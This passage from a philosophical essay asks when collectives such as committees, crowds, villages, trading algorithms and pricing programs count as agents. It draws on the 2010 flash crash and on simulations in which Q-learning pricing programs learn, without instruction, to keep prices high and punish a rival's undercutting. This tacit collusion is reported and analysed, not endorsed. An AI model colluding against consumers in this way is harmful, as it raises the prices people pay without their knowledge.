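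Dennett's answer works only for systems with a wide range of behaviour. A table that covers every combination of *k* yes-or-no facts needs 2ᵏ entries, which is 16 for four facts but about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300, too many for any group to use. A table of about 16 entries could cover everything a traffic jam does in pursuit of its supposed wish to survive, so we can't infer from the jam's success how it is organised. An interpretivist who relies on Dennett's answer therefore has to require much more varied behaviour before she calls a collective an agent.

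She could instead deny that the machine behaves as an intelligent person would. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues along these lines that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, explains its lack of intelligence. One difference is that the machine has no replies left once its hour is up. Block considered this objection and replied that people can't talk for ever either, and that the programmers could prepare enough conversation to last a lifetime.

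Bruno Mölder, an interpretivist whose view Strohmaier discusses, answered a related example in which a computer on Mars controls a human body with no brain. He held that everyday psychology limits what we may interpret. In everyday psychology, we ascribe beliefs to people but not to tables or lecterns, and we don't take ascribing them to things with empty heads seriously. This doesn't help much with groups, because people readily ascribe beliefs to markets and mobs. Mölder's answer also relies on what is inside the head, which a strict interpretivist is supposed to ignore.

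### Opening the black box

Tollefsen's interpreter could predict Ford's response to a rise in petrol prices without considering its managers. Fabian Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, rejects treating organisations as black boxes in this way. He defends *internalist corporate interpretivism*, the view that we should ascribe beliefs, desires and intentions to an organised collective mainly from evidence of what its members believe, want and intend when they take part in its internal processes. He holds that we can't interpret a collective accurately in any other way.

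Suppose a supermarket sells milk for less than it pays. It may be trying to attract customers, or it may have a false belief about what milk costs because someone misread an invoice. The two might look the same from outside for months. An interpreter can find out which is true by asking the people who set the prices. If they misread the invoice, she can predict that the price will rise as soon as somebody notices.

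List and Pettit could accept this use of inside knowledge, since they allow that a group's make-up is indirect evidence of how it will perform. But Corver treats such knowledge as the primary evidence of what the group thinks and wants.

Requiring certain inner workings would help exclude some collectives that look like agents only from outside. Strohmaier points out that we could roughly predict humanity's behaviour by ascribing to it an intention to warm the planet. List and Pettit's rationality standards exclude this intention because humanity also closes coal plants, but they would not exclude it if the plants stayed open. An internalist could still point out that humanity, like the stadium crowd, has no process in which people form intentions on its behalf.

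But a sceptic can use the same evidence to argue that there is no group agent at all. If an interpreter has to learn what the members believe and intend, perhaps the group's supposed intentions are only the members' own. *Re-bunking corporate agency* calls this the charge of illusion and defends corporate agents against it.

An internalist can reply that evidence about the members may support a conclusion that isn't about them. For example, the board's votes on the premises committed the cooperative to a repair that most of the board opposed. But this doesn't answer the sceptic, because the member-level baseline can include the votes and the rule.

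### Two committees with the same five members

Strohmaier argued that outward behaviour can't always determine what a group intends. His example is a philosophy department that fills each committee by drawing five names from an urn, then puts the names back before the next draw. By chance, the teaching committee and the public engagement committee get the same five members. (In a department of twenty, the odds against this are 15,503 to 1.)

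He stipulates that the committees consist only of their members, so whatever one committee does to the outside world, the other does too. If the five people send out a text about teaching methods, an interpretivist can still tell from the signature which committee meant to send it. But suppose the teaching committee decides to hide alarm clocks around the department as a prank. Outsiders can observe only five people buying clocks and hiding them.

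An interpretivist can answer that the committees also differ in what they are disposed to do. If the department threatened to fire them, the teaching committee would own up. Strohmaier therefore constructs a case in which nobody could get an answer. For some obscure bureaucratic reason, each committee can abolish itself or the other simply by intending to. At a joint meeting, a member announces that they will toss a coin:

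- If it lands heads, each committee will intend to abolish itself.
- If it lands tails, each will intend to abolish the other.

The coin lands heads, and both committees cease to exist. Neither could have said before the toss what it was going to intend, and neither exists afterwards to be asked. An outside observer would have seen the same thing if the coin had landed tails. But the five people know that it landed heads, so Strohmaier concludes that each committee intended to abolish itself and that interpretivism can't explain why this is true.

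A functionalist, who identifies attitudes by their causal roles, can look at what happened in the meeting. Strohmaier suggests that a state might count as a group's intention only if it has the right causal connection to the group's representation of itself. Here the five members thought of themselves as two different committees, and each intention was connected to one of these ways of thinking. He offers this as one option among many and says functionalists would need independent reasons to accept it.

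He considers four replies:

- **There is only one group.** But the teaching committee has duties that the public engagement committee lacks, so they can't be identical.
- **It is indeterminate which committee intended what.** But all five members would tell the same story about the meeting.
- **The committees had no intentions.** But they were ordinary, reasonably rational committees, and if they don't qualify as agents, few groups will.
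- **The discussion counts as outward behaviour.** But then interpretivism about groups hardly differs from functionalism.

The reply that the committees' intentions are indeterminate seems stronger than Strohmaier allows. Dennett accepts that when two interpretations fit equally well, there may be no further fact about which is right. He can agree with the members that the coin landed heads and that one of them read out a certain sentence. But he would deny that these events gave the two committees different intentions, and the members' memories don't settle whether they did.

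However, this reply is harder to accept when we apply it to individuals. Suppose a woman silently decides to forgive her brother and dies a second later, before anyone could have asked her. Most people would say that she forgave him, even if her decision was as unpredictable as the coin toss. An interpretivist who finds the committees' last intentions indeterminate should probably say that hers was indeterminate too.

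Strohmaier's example shows at most that outward behaviour can't distinguish between two groups that everyone already accepts as agents. Strohmaier doesn't present it as a case of counting too many agents. The example gives us a reason to look inside groups, but a requirement on their inner workings will reduce the number of agents only if it is demanding. A functionalist who described the role of a belief loosely enough could find a belief in a traffic jam, where cars leaving at the front cause a change that spreads backwards through the queue.

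### Has the interpretivist changed her view?

Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, attributes to Dennett and Davidson the idea that our best judgments about what someone believes cannot differ from what they really believe. Whether an interpretivist can accept a condition on a group's inner workings depends on what we let the ideal interpreter examine.

Two courts could give the same rulings in every possible case even though the judges of one argue about the law and the clerks of the other copy their rulings from a binder. If the ideal interpreter may consider only the rulings, she has to ascribe the same beliefs to both courts. She can still interview the judges to find out how their court would rule in future, so Corver's claim, as long as it is only about evidence, is compatible with this kind of interpretivism.

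If the interpreter may look inside and conclude that the court with the binder has no beliefs, then predictable behaviour is no longer enough. This abandons Dennett's criterion but not the broader idea that Byrne describes, because the interpreter's best judgment could still determine what is true. A functionalist would expect her to agree with him about the two courts, and he and the interpretivist might never disagree about which collectives are agents. He would say that she had discovered a fact about how the courts work, while the interpretivist would say that having beliefs is just being interpretable in this way.

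### Groups whose members don't understand them

An inner condition could also exclude too much. If a group's members had to understand what the group was doing, a swarm of bees would fail, because no bee needs to know that the swarm is choosing between two boxes. The same requirement applied to neurons would exclude people, since no neuron understands what a person is doing. Strohmaier makes the related point about functionalism that a definition of intention can't mention the awareness of a group's members if it is also meant to apply to individuals.

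A more plausible requirement is that the system has some state that carries its goals or beliefs and guides what it does. In a court, this state is the judges' shared understanding of earlier rulings. In a swarm, it might be the amount of dancing for each box, since that reflects how good the scouts have found the box and affects where the swarm goes. The table compares four possible conditions.

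| Inner condition | Court | Honeybee swarm | Traffic jam | Ticket bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't work from a lookup table | Passes | Passes | Passes | Pass |
| Its members understand what it is doing | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fail |
| Some state carries its goals or beliefs and guides it | Passes | Probably passes | Fails | Fail |
| It also represents itself as a group | Passes | Doubtful | Fails | Fail |

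Excluding lookup tables doesn't rule out the jam or the ticket bots, because neither uses them. Requiring that members understand the group rules out both, but it also rules out the swarm. Someone who thinks that only organisations of people can be group agents may welcome that result, but would need a reason other than the members' simplicity. Corver avoids the problem if his claim covers only organisations whose members have beliefs and intentions, but then we can't use it to decide about bees.

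The condition about a guiding state does best on these examples, though whether the swarm meets it depends on what counts as carrying a goal. The condition should also require that the state affects what the group does. Suppose the owners of the ticket bots add a shared file containing the instruction "sell every ticket before the concert". If no bot reads the file, it has no effect on their behavior. An experimenter could test whether the file guides the bots by changing the instruction to "keep ten tickets for sale at the door" and seeing whether they hold ten back.

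The same kind of experiment distinguishes Block's machine from a person. If someone changes one of the machine's stored answers about the weather, its other answers stay the same, whereas a person who changes her mind about the weather also changes her answers about umbrellas and picnics. A strict interpretivist can't count this difference against the machine, because before the change its answers were as sensible as hers.

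## Whether cheap, graded agency does any harm

An interpretivist who doesn't want to look inside groups can instead adopt the graded view and accept that crowds and traffic jams have a little agency. She can then ask why this should worry anyone.

### A little agency almost everywhere

Dennett held that no single improvement turns a thermostat into a real believer, and he later took the same view of living things. In *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and Dennett (2020) urged biologists to treat cells and tissues as agents. Biologists already say that antibodies seek their targets, but they usually add that this is only a metaphor. Levin and Dennett thought this caution kept biologists from exploring promising hypotheses. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2020), they rank minds by the size of their goals. A single cell's goals are about as big as the cell, while animals and swarms such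 as anthills can pursue larger ones.

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, has turned this into a research programme. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022), he argues that nobody can draw a line between real minds and things that merely behave as if they had minds, because engineers can now build the cases in between. A person who controls a device through electrodes in her brain might be 95% human and 5% robot, while a robot containing some cultured human brain cells might be only 5% human. Any other mixture is possible, and Levin thinks no percentage could mark the point at which a mind begins.

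This argument doesn't show that everything has a little agency. No exact number of grains makes a heap, but a single grain isn't a heap even to a slight degree.

In practice Levin does not ascribe knowledge to everything. A thermos keeps soup hot and lemonade cold, but he doesn't say that it knows which to do, because basic thermodynamics explains the thermos at least as well and is just as useful for building a better one. He places systems on a scale of *persuadability*, according to which kind of tool works best for changing what they do. For example, a researcher can train a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts, but nobody will manage this in our lifetimes by controlling its neurons one by one. Levin suspects that training would also work on some systems that biologists regard as mere mechanisms. Models of gene networks show several kinds of learning, so doctors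 might one day train such networks with timed doses of a drug.

We can ask the same question about collectives. The best way to dissolve a traffic jam is to change how one or more cars drive. Stewards can turn a crowd around with a sign, but only by persuading the people who read it. A regulator can fine a firm, and the firm may change its policy even if no manager loses any money. By this standard the firm has some agency, the crowd has little beyond that of its members, and the jam has none. However, the jam has none only because another description of it works better, which is also why the compression reply excluded it. The graded view doesn't by itself determine which systems have no agency.

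Some scientists would start the scale much higher. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell told Quanta Magazine (2026) that he understands agency as the capacity to act in the world for reasons of one's own. A thermostat presumably lacks this capacity, since the reason for heating the room is its owner's. A gradualist could reply that Mitchell has only reserved the word "agency" for the upper part of the scale. Their disagreement may be only about words, depending on what else follows from being an agent.

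### Three assumptions behind "harmless"

Anyone who says that cheap agency does no harm is relying on three claims:

1. A system with only a little agency has no moral status and bears no responsibility.
2. We can measure how much agency a system has.
3. Law and morality can work with such amounts.

Something has *moral status* if others ought to consider its interests for its own sake, and it bears *responsibility* if it can deserve blame. A newborn has moral status but no responsibility.

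### From agency to blame

List gives a good reason to think that having a little agency doesn't make something morally responsible. In List's account, an agent has free will if it can choose between alternatives and its own intentions make the difference to what it does. Judges don't blame a sleepwalker who hurts someone, because he doesn't meet these conditions. To be morally responsible, an agent must also be capable of moral thought. Great apes plausibly have free will in this sense, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought.

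List ascribes free will to apes but not to thermostats or chess computers, because we can explain these devices without mentioning choices. To explain a chess computer, we need only a rule that assigns a next move to every position. List notes the possible objection that we haven't eliminated choice if we have to mention the program's goal to state the rule. But even if the objection succeeds, a chess computer can't think about right and wrong, so it wouldn't be to blame for its moves.

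Legal standing is another separate matter. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. The examples below mostly follow his.

| Combination | Example | Fourie's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral, human | An adult who keeps a promise | Conventional |
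| Individual, legal, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Collective, legal, non-human | A corporation that sues | Conventional |
| Collective, moral, human | A nation blamed for atrocities | Contested |
| Collective, legal, human | A people liable for reparations | Contested |
| Collective, moral, non-human | A corporation with moral duties | Contested |
| Individual, legal, non-human | An animal or AI system with legal duties | Controversial |
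| Individual, moral, non-human | An AI system that deserves blame | Controversial |

None of the three dimensions measures how much agency something has. A corporation counts as non-human because the law treats it as an entity distinct from the people in it. If the residents of a village registered it as a company, it would move to another row even if everyone behaved as before. Fourie also distinguishes legal personhood, the status of being able to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to change them by acting. A newborn has legal personhood but can't sign a contract. The law can give something standing regardless of how well it pursues goals, so calling a crowd a faint agent doesn't give it a right to sue.

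It is less clear that a little agency brings no moral status. Many philosophers think only conscious beings have moral status, and according to SelfAwarePatterns' *The beginnings of purpose* (2020), Levin and Dennett are careful not to say that simple agents are conscious. But Levin doesn't regard low-grade agency as morally neutral. He uses the term *Self* for something that can pursue goals, own memories, and be rewarded and punished, on a larger scale than any of its parts could. He also warns that underestimating what a system can do leads to ethical problems as well as practical ones.

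Suppose that frustrating a desire matters morally even if nobody feels the frustration. Twenty ticket bots form 1,048,555 groups of two or more. If each group's desire to sell out counted for a millionth as much as a person's desire, the groups' desires together would count for slightly more than one person's. With one more bot, they would count for about two people's. Giving each group's desire a tiny weight therefore doesn't make cheap agency harmless, because the number of groups roughly doubles with each added bot.

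The gradualist's best reply is that most of these groups have no agency at all, because we can predict nothing more by ascribing desires to them than we can from the one-dollar rule. This reply seems right, but it answers the objection with the member-level baseline and doesn't need the claim that a little agency is harmless.

### Whether agency has a scale

Levin proposes comparing agents by how far their goals reach in space and time. A bacterium follows nearby chemical gradients and has very little memory. A dog plans further ahead, but can't care about what will happen in the next town in two weeks. A person can devote her life to a cause that will outlast her. Levin adds that the degree of cognition is "not a single parameter", since a system may have a large capacity of one kind and a small one of another.

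This makes some comparisons easy and others impossible. The dog exceeds the bacterium in every respect that Levin mentions. A pension fund plans forty years ahead and invests on several continents, but may take months to react to something new, while a dog reacts in a second to thousands of things the fund would never notice. Neither has more agency overall unless someone decides how much weight to give foresight and quick reactions. A gradualist can therefore say that people have more agency than thermostats, but she can't score every collective on a single scale.

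Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, measures such as MacDermott and colleagues' score show only how well a formal model fits a system. One difficulty is specifying the goal. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win by a certain margin or within a certain time. A crowd may want to leave the stadium, or to leave within ten minutes. In each case, the alternative goals predict nearly the same behaviour but can receive different scores.

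Measurement is also difficult when agents influence one another. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. That requires considering what the rival thinks it will do, which depends on what the rival thinks it thinks, and so on. The standard way of solving such games requires calculations that grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The parts of every group influence one another, so measurement is hardest in the cases where a gradualist about groups needs it.

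Their conclusion is too strong if it means that the answers depend on the observer's opinion. Once someone has specified the goal and the model, how well they fit is a matter of fact, as Dennett held about the intentional stance. A rough calculation may also be possible when an exact one isn't. But two observers who specify the goal differently can correctly arrive at different amounts of agency.

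Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this holds for agency in general. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. In each case, they argue, the answer depends on an earlier choice:

- **Boundary:** When a person is using a stick, we can count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings.
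- **Source of action:** We could say that a wall hit by a wrecking ball performs the action of falling over, but it seems better to trace the action to the ball and its operator. Which things count as sources depends on which variables we include in a causal model.
- **Goal:** Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. We need some principle for dismissing goals like this one.
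- **Adaptation:** A program that always responds to the same input in the same way adapts if any change in its output counts. It doesn't adapt if only a change in its rule counts.

Abel and colleagues call such a set of choices a *reference frame*. The term suggests a comparison with speed. A woman sitting on a train is moving at 100 km/h relative to the ground and not at all relative to her seat. Speed is still objective, because anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one figure into the other. We have no such rule for converting an amount of agency from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues leave a precise mathematical definition of a frame to future work.

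If Abel and colleagues are right, "this crowd isn't an agent" is true in some frames and false in others, so the critic can't simply assume it. The same goes for "this court is an agent." To treat the crowd and the court differently, an interpretivist has to say which frames are better. Abel and colleagues call the choice arbitrary, but their argument shows only that we have to choose a frame. They suggest that we might choose frames by how much they help us predict or explain. If so, we again have to ask what ascribing agency to the crowd adds to what we can predict from its members.

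### Sixty polluters and a village

Suppose sixty of the hundred residents of a village each pour a can of old engine oil into a stream, and the oil does £60,000 of damage to a fish farm. The village has no council, and nobody organised the dumping. If only the sixty are responsible, each owes £1,000.

Now a gradualist says that the village itself wanted to get rid of the oil cheaply, and that it has 5% as much agency as a person. This could affect the bill in at least two ways. We could weight each party by its agency, so that each polluter counts as 1 and the village as 0.05. The village's share would then be

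£60,000 × 0.05 / 60.05 ≈ £50

Or we could hold the village responsible for 5% of the damage, which is £3,000. Either way, the village has no money, so its hundred residents have to split its share equally.

| How the village counts | Village's share | Each polluter pays | Each other resident pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | £0 | £1,000 | £0 |
| As 0.05 of a person | £50 | £999.67 | £0.50 |
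| As responsible for 5% | £3,000 | £980 | £30 |

The first method is nearly harmless. Under the second, forty people who did nothing pay £1,200 between them, and every polluter saves £20. If another way of measuring agency put the village's at 20% instead of 5%, each polluter would pay £920 and each of the others £120. We can't tell from the amount of agency which method to use, and nobody can say which way of measuring agency is right.

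The gradualist will prefer the first method, but it works only if the village is the only group that counts. Sixty polluters form about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ groups of two or more. If each group had a millionth of a person's agency, their combined weight would be so great that the sixty people together would owe far less than a penny.

She might object that blame, unlike money, doesn't have to be divided up. If two people push a stranger's car off a cliff, each can be fully to blame. The village could then bear a little blame of its own without reducing anyone else's. Nobody could use the village's blame as an excuse to the fish farmer, but it is hard to see what he could do with the additional blame, since the village has no policy that anyone could get it to reconsider.

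The situation changes if a parish council voted for the dumping and the residents did as it told them. The farmer could then demand that the council reverse its decision, which might protect the stream even after all the residents had moved away. Fourie cites the philosopher Virginia Held for the view that a collective with a decision procedure can be morally responsible. Held thought that even a random collection of people can be responsible for some failures to act, such as when they all stand by although it is obvious what they should do. But on this view, a group can be blamed for a decision like the council's because it has a procedure for deciding, not because it has passed some point on a scale.

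Courts do work with degrees of fault. They often divide the cost of a road accident between two drivers, for example 70% to 30%, but both drivers are fully agents. Lawmakers also recognise that children become competent gradually, but they often set a fixed age for doing a certain thing, such as signing a contract. They could likewise set requirements that a group must meet before anyone can sue it, but they would then need a clear threshold, which the graded view can't provide.

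Those who would otherwise bear responsibility may also be tempted to spread it more widely. Fourie thinks we may need to give some AI systems legal agency, because their actions may be hard to trace to any particular human decision. But he insists that this should supplement the responsibility of developers and owners, not replace it. If the village's share had likewise come on top of the polluters' debts, each polluter would still have owed £1,000.

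### Explaining what villagers do without a village agent

It may be possible to explain what a group does by its beliefs and desires without making it even slightly an agent. In *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, Roelofs proposes a kind of explanation that lies between adding up individual attitudes and ascribing attitudes to a group agent. On this view, people *jointly* want something if each wants it and they are disposed to act together to get it when none could get it alone. They jointly believe something under similar conditions.

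Shared wishes often aren't enough to make people act together. Five friends may each want to go to a bar together but all stay at home because none knows that the others want to go. People may also fail to agree on a plan, or each may hope the others will do the work. Roelofs calls whatever prevents these failures *corporality*, which includes open communication, the ability to coordinate, and enough motivation for everyone to do their part. A village of a hundred people who talk regularly and care about one another may have a lot of it. If they all want the stream clean and believe that a filter would clean it, we can predict they will build one.

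Such a village is *quasi-agential*. It tends to act on its joint beliefs and desires, but it has no views on questions that divide the residents. If we ascribe to it whatever most residents believe, its beliefs may contradict one another, as the housing board's majority votes did.

This view handles blame better than the graded view does. In a reply to Roelofs, Olle Blomberg takes him to hold that if three people jointly believe a contradiction, a critic should criticize each of them and not the group. By the same reasoning, we can say that the villagers jointly decided to dump their oil without counting the group as a further party that owes something. The view also excludes the easy cases, because cars in a jam don't share a plan and the ticket bots have no wishes to make known to one another.

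The villagers' case doesn't refute interpretivism, even though intentional explanation succeeds there without a group agent. The interpretivist's criterion concerns attitudes that we ascribe to a single thing, and we ascribe these attitudes to the villagers in the plural. The member-level baseline can therefore include these attitudes. Roelofs accepts that we could in principle explain everything the villagers do by explaining each villager individually. The joint explanation is useful because it spares us from listing what each villager thinks about all the others.

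A village can still have more or less corporality, but these are degrees of something definite, such as how many residents know about the plan or would help to dig. Blomberg also doubts that a narrow range of views distinguishes quasi-agential groups from group agents, since a jury has few views too. He suggests a better distinction based on whether members often adjust what they do to fit what the group has decided, as they do in a group agent. The residents who obeyed the parish council did this, unlike the sixty who each poured out a can of oil.

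The main limitation of this kind of explanation is that the members must have beliefs and desires of their own. It can replace talk of faint agency in villages and crowds, but not in a swarm of bees if the bees are too simple to want the same home. Whether it works for programs depends on whether each program has attitudes it can share with the others, and the one-dollar rule doesn't require programs to have such attitudes.

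## Trading algorithms and the flash crash of 2010

People readily speak of trading programs as acting together, even though the programs may have no wishes to share. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, an event now called the flash crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) cites a survey from that June in which over 80% of US retail financial advisers put much of the blame on computer systems and high-frequency trading. Someone might say "the algorithms dumped the market", which sounds like a description of one large agent's action.

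### Thirteen minutes down, twenty-three minutes up

Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the executive summary, which contains most of the figures below. The crash began in the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 share index, or a little over $50,000 at the time.

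Worries about European debt had already unsettled traders. By 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-Minis had fallen 55% since the morning, to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale finished in about 20 minutes. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using manual trading and programs based on price and time as well as volume.

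| Time | What happened in the E-Mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls about 3%. High-frequency traders, who had built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, 49% of all volume, but buy only about 200 more than they sell. The price falls another 1.7% |
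| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically stops trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and starts to rise |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes, while prices are rising rapidly |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to where it was before the crash |

Kirilenko and colleagues calculate that the E-Mini fell 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the pause and rose 6.4% in the 23 minutes after it.

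### Sixteen accounts with small inventories

"The algorithms" could mean the high-frequency traders, the fund's program, or every program in the market. High-frequency traders are the most natural candidates for a group because they traded so much with one another. But in the worst 15 seconds they bought slightly more in total than they sold. They had sold about 2,000 contracts in the preceding minutes, while the fund's program sold about 35,000 before the pause.

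For the final version of the study, published in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identified the account on each side of every trade. They first looked for accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions. To qualify, an account's end-of-day position had to average no more than 5% of its daily trading volume from 3 to 5 May. They classified the 16 most active of these accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts from 3 May through the day of the crash, 6 May.

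The small positions on the first three days prove little, because the researchers had picked the accounts for having them. The fourth day, 6 May, was a real test, because an account stayed in the category however it behaved that day. The researchers also found no significant change in how the traders' inventories moved with prices from second to second while prices were falling. An earlier version of the paper estimates that the traders reduced their joint inventory by about 0.5% per second, enough to halve it in about 140 seconds.

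The member-level baseline can therefore explain the rapid trading with one rule: each program buys and sells continually but reduces its holdings when they get too large. Once the fund's sales had filled the programs' inventories, there were few buyers for their contracts except other programs with the same rule. The regulators' staff called the result a "hot potato" effect. In those 15 seconds, the high-frequency traders' volume was about 135 times their net purchases, because contracts they passed to one another added to the volume but not to the group's inventory.

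An observer could say that the group wanted to keep its inventory below about 4,000 contracts. This would predict the total well. But 16 programs that each keep to a limit of 250 can't hold more than 4,000 between them, so a desire of the group adds nothing. (The real limits surely differed. The researchers published results only for whole categories, to protect confidentiality, so the rule for each program is an inference from how the accounts were chosen and how they traded together.)

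### How the selling sped itself up

According to Donald Marron's *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), the fund's program sold so quickly because its sales increased trading volume, and the higher volume made it sell faster. Inventory limits don't explain the program's speed.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose other traders would exchange *B* contracts a minute anyway, and each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times in all before someone keeps it. If the program always sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, its sales *s* settle where

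*s* = 0.09(*B* + *ks*), so *s* = 0.09*B* / (1 − 0.09*k*)

With *B* at 10,000, the program's sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute if each contract changes hands once, about 1,640 if each changes hands five times, and 9,000 if each changes hands ten times. If *k* is more than about 11, sales grow every minute until the program has nothing left to sell. The fund's program and the programs that pass contracts on don't need to have any information about each other. Each reacts to a quantity that the others affect, as drivers do in a traffic jam.

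Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry did not accept the official account. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data firm Nanex argued that the fund never placed orders that would execute immediately, while two other researchers found that half of its orders were of that kind. This disagreement matters for judging how much the fund contributed to the crash, but it has little bearing on collective agency, because neither side's explanation relies on a goal that the programs shared.

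The behaviour of individual shares gives a further reason to doubt that the algorithms shared a goal. At about 2:45, many firms' trading systems stopped automatically because prices had moved past preset limits. Like Searle's people running from the rain, each system was reacting to the same event, though from outside this might have looked like a coordinated withdrawal. With so few offers left, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000, which were placeholder prices that nobody expected to trade at. Some shares went on falling while the E-Mini was already recovering, so an interpreter who ascribed one goal to all the algorithms would have to say that they wanted prices to fall in one market and rise in the other.

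### Five seconds without trades

The pause at 2:45:28 resembles an unplanned experiment. The exchange's software stops trading when a chain of automatic sell orders could push the price too far, which for the E-Mini meant more than six index points. For five seconds traders could place, change and cancel orders, but not trade. The exchange then held an auction to find a new starting price.

If a collective had been trying to drive prices down, we would expect its members to use the five-second pause to line up more sales and then resume selling. Instead, the pressure to sell eased, more buyers appeared and the price rose. This is evidence that no collective still had an unmet goal of driving prices down at 2:45.

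The pause is weaker evidence than a planned experiment would give. The exchange's software triggered it because the fall was extreme, and an extreme fall might have been about to end anyway. The pause also gave human buyers time to notice that contracts were cheap, so a group that wanted a lower price could have kept trying and been outbid.

What the sellers did during the recovery is therefore more informative than the recovery itself. The fund's program had about 40,000 contracts left at the time of the pause, and sold them in the next six minutes as prices rose. These sales follow from the program's rule, which did not depend on price, because volume was still high. Taken alone, they would also fit an agent that was still trying to force prices down. Kirilenko and colleagues also counted the trades of accounts that had clearly built up a position in one direction by the end of the day.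 The sellers sold about 6,200 contracts a minute, net, during the fall and 4,900 during the recovery, while the buyers increased their purchases from about 3,700 a minute to 4,900. So heavy selling continued after the pause, and prices recovered once buyers could match it.

A second fall in prices wouldn't have shown that the algorithms wanted one, because sixteen traders with full inventories and a program that ignored prices could have caused it as easily as the first.

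### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Some pricing programs seem to return to a goal after an interruption. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated competing firms that each let a program set its price. Nobody instructed the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

In the main experiment there were two firms, and each could choose from 15 prices. Every program kept a table with a row for each pair of prices that the firms might have charged last time (15 × 15 = 225 rows) and a column for each price it could charge next. Each of the 3,375 entries was an estimate of the firm's own future profit from charging that price in that situation. After every round the program corrected one entry:

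new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The number *α* sets how quickly the program learns, and 0.95 is the weight it gives to profit one round later. The program usually charged the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried a random one, less and less often. This method is called *Q-learning*. The programs typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds before their behavior stabilized.

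Each unit cost 1 to make. If each firm sought only the highest profit in the current round, both would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223. If they set prices to maximise their joint profit, both would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337. Calvano and colleagues measured how far the programs got from the first outcome towards the second:

profit gain = (actual profit − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223)

The gain was typically between 70% and 90%, but it fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

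High prices alone don't show that the programs had learned to support one another, because the programs might just not have learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues tested this by forcing one program to cut its price for a single round, then letting both follow what they had learned. The rival cut its price in the next round. Prices stayed low for a few rounds, then gradually rose to about their earlier level. Economists call the low prices a *punishment* because they take away the undercutter's gain.

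Under the experiment's demand formula, one round of punishment is enough to make undercutting unprofitable. Suppose both firms charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.66, its most profitable reply. It earns 0.412 in that round instead of 0.337, a gain of about 0.074. If both then charge the competitive price for one round, it loses about 0.114, or 0.109 after discounting for the one-round delay, which is more than it gained.

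### What a single owner would do

These programs pass a test that the trading algorithms failed, because they restore high prices after a disturbance by temporarily lowering them. An interpretivist might conclude that the pair wants high profits.

However, the detour is hard to explain if the pair is one agent. If one company owned both firms and a clerk cut one price by mistake, the company would correct the mistake at once. In the example above, the two firms together earn 0.675 a round at the high price and 0.446 at the competitive one, so every round of punishment would cost the company 0.229. Punishment makes sense only as a deterrent, and a single owner has no reason to deter itself.

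A defender of collective agency could reply that organisations often accept losses to discipline their members, as when a firm dismisses a skilled employee for stealing. But the firm has a rule against theft that managers can apply to anyone. The pricing programs have only two tables of estimates, each about one firm's own profit, and these tables are enough to predict both the punishment and the return to high prices.

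Economists describe this outcome as an equilibrium between two separate profit-seekers. An equilibrium can be very stable without anyone jointly aiming at it. For example, drivers in Britain keep left, and if a visitor strays to the right, other drivers soon hoot and flash their lights, and the visitor moves back. Each driver's wish to avoid a crash can explain this.

The equilibrium explanation is also about as short as the collective one. Writing out what each program does in all 225 situations takes about 880 bits, or 1,760 for the pair. Both "they want to keep prices high" and "each wants its own long-run profit and will be undercut if it undercuts the other" are far shorter. The equilibrium explanation also predicts the price war, which the collective one doesn't.

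The two programs also don't form a collective agent under Jørgensen and colleagues' definition, because they could have settled into a worse equilibrium. At the competitive price, neither firm gains by changing its price on its own. The same reasoning ruled out the two colleagues who might have kept the old file format. The programs' policies are also fixed once learning stops. If customers' tastes changed, the programs would keep punishing and forgiving at prices that no longer made sense until someone let them learn again.

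### Language models that fear price wars

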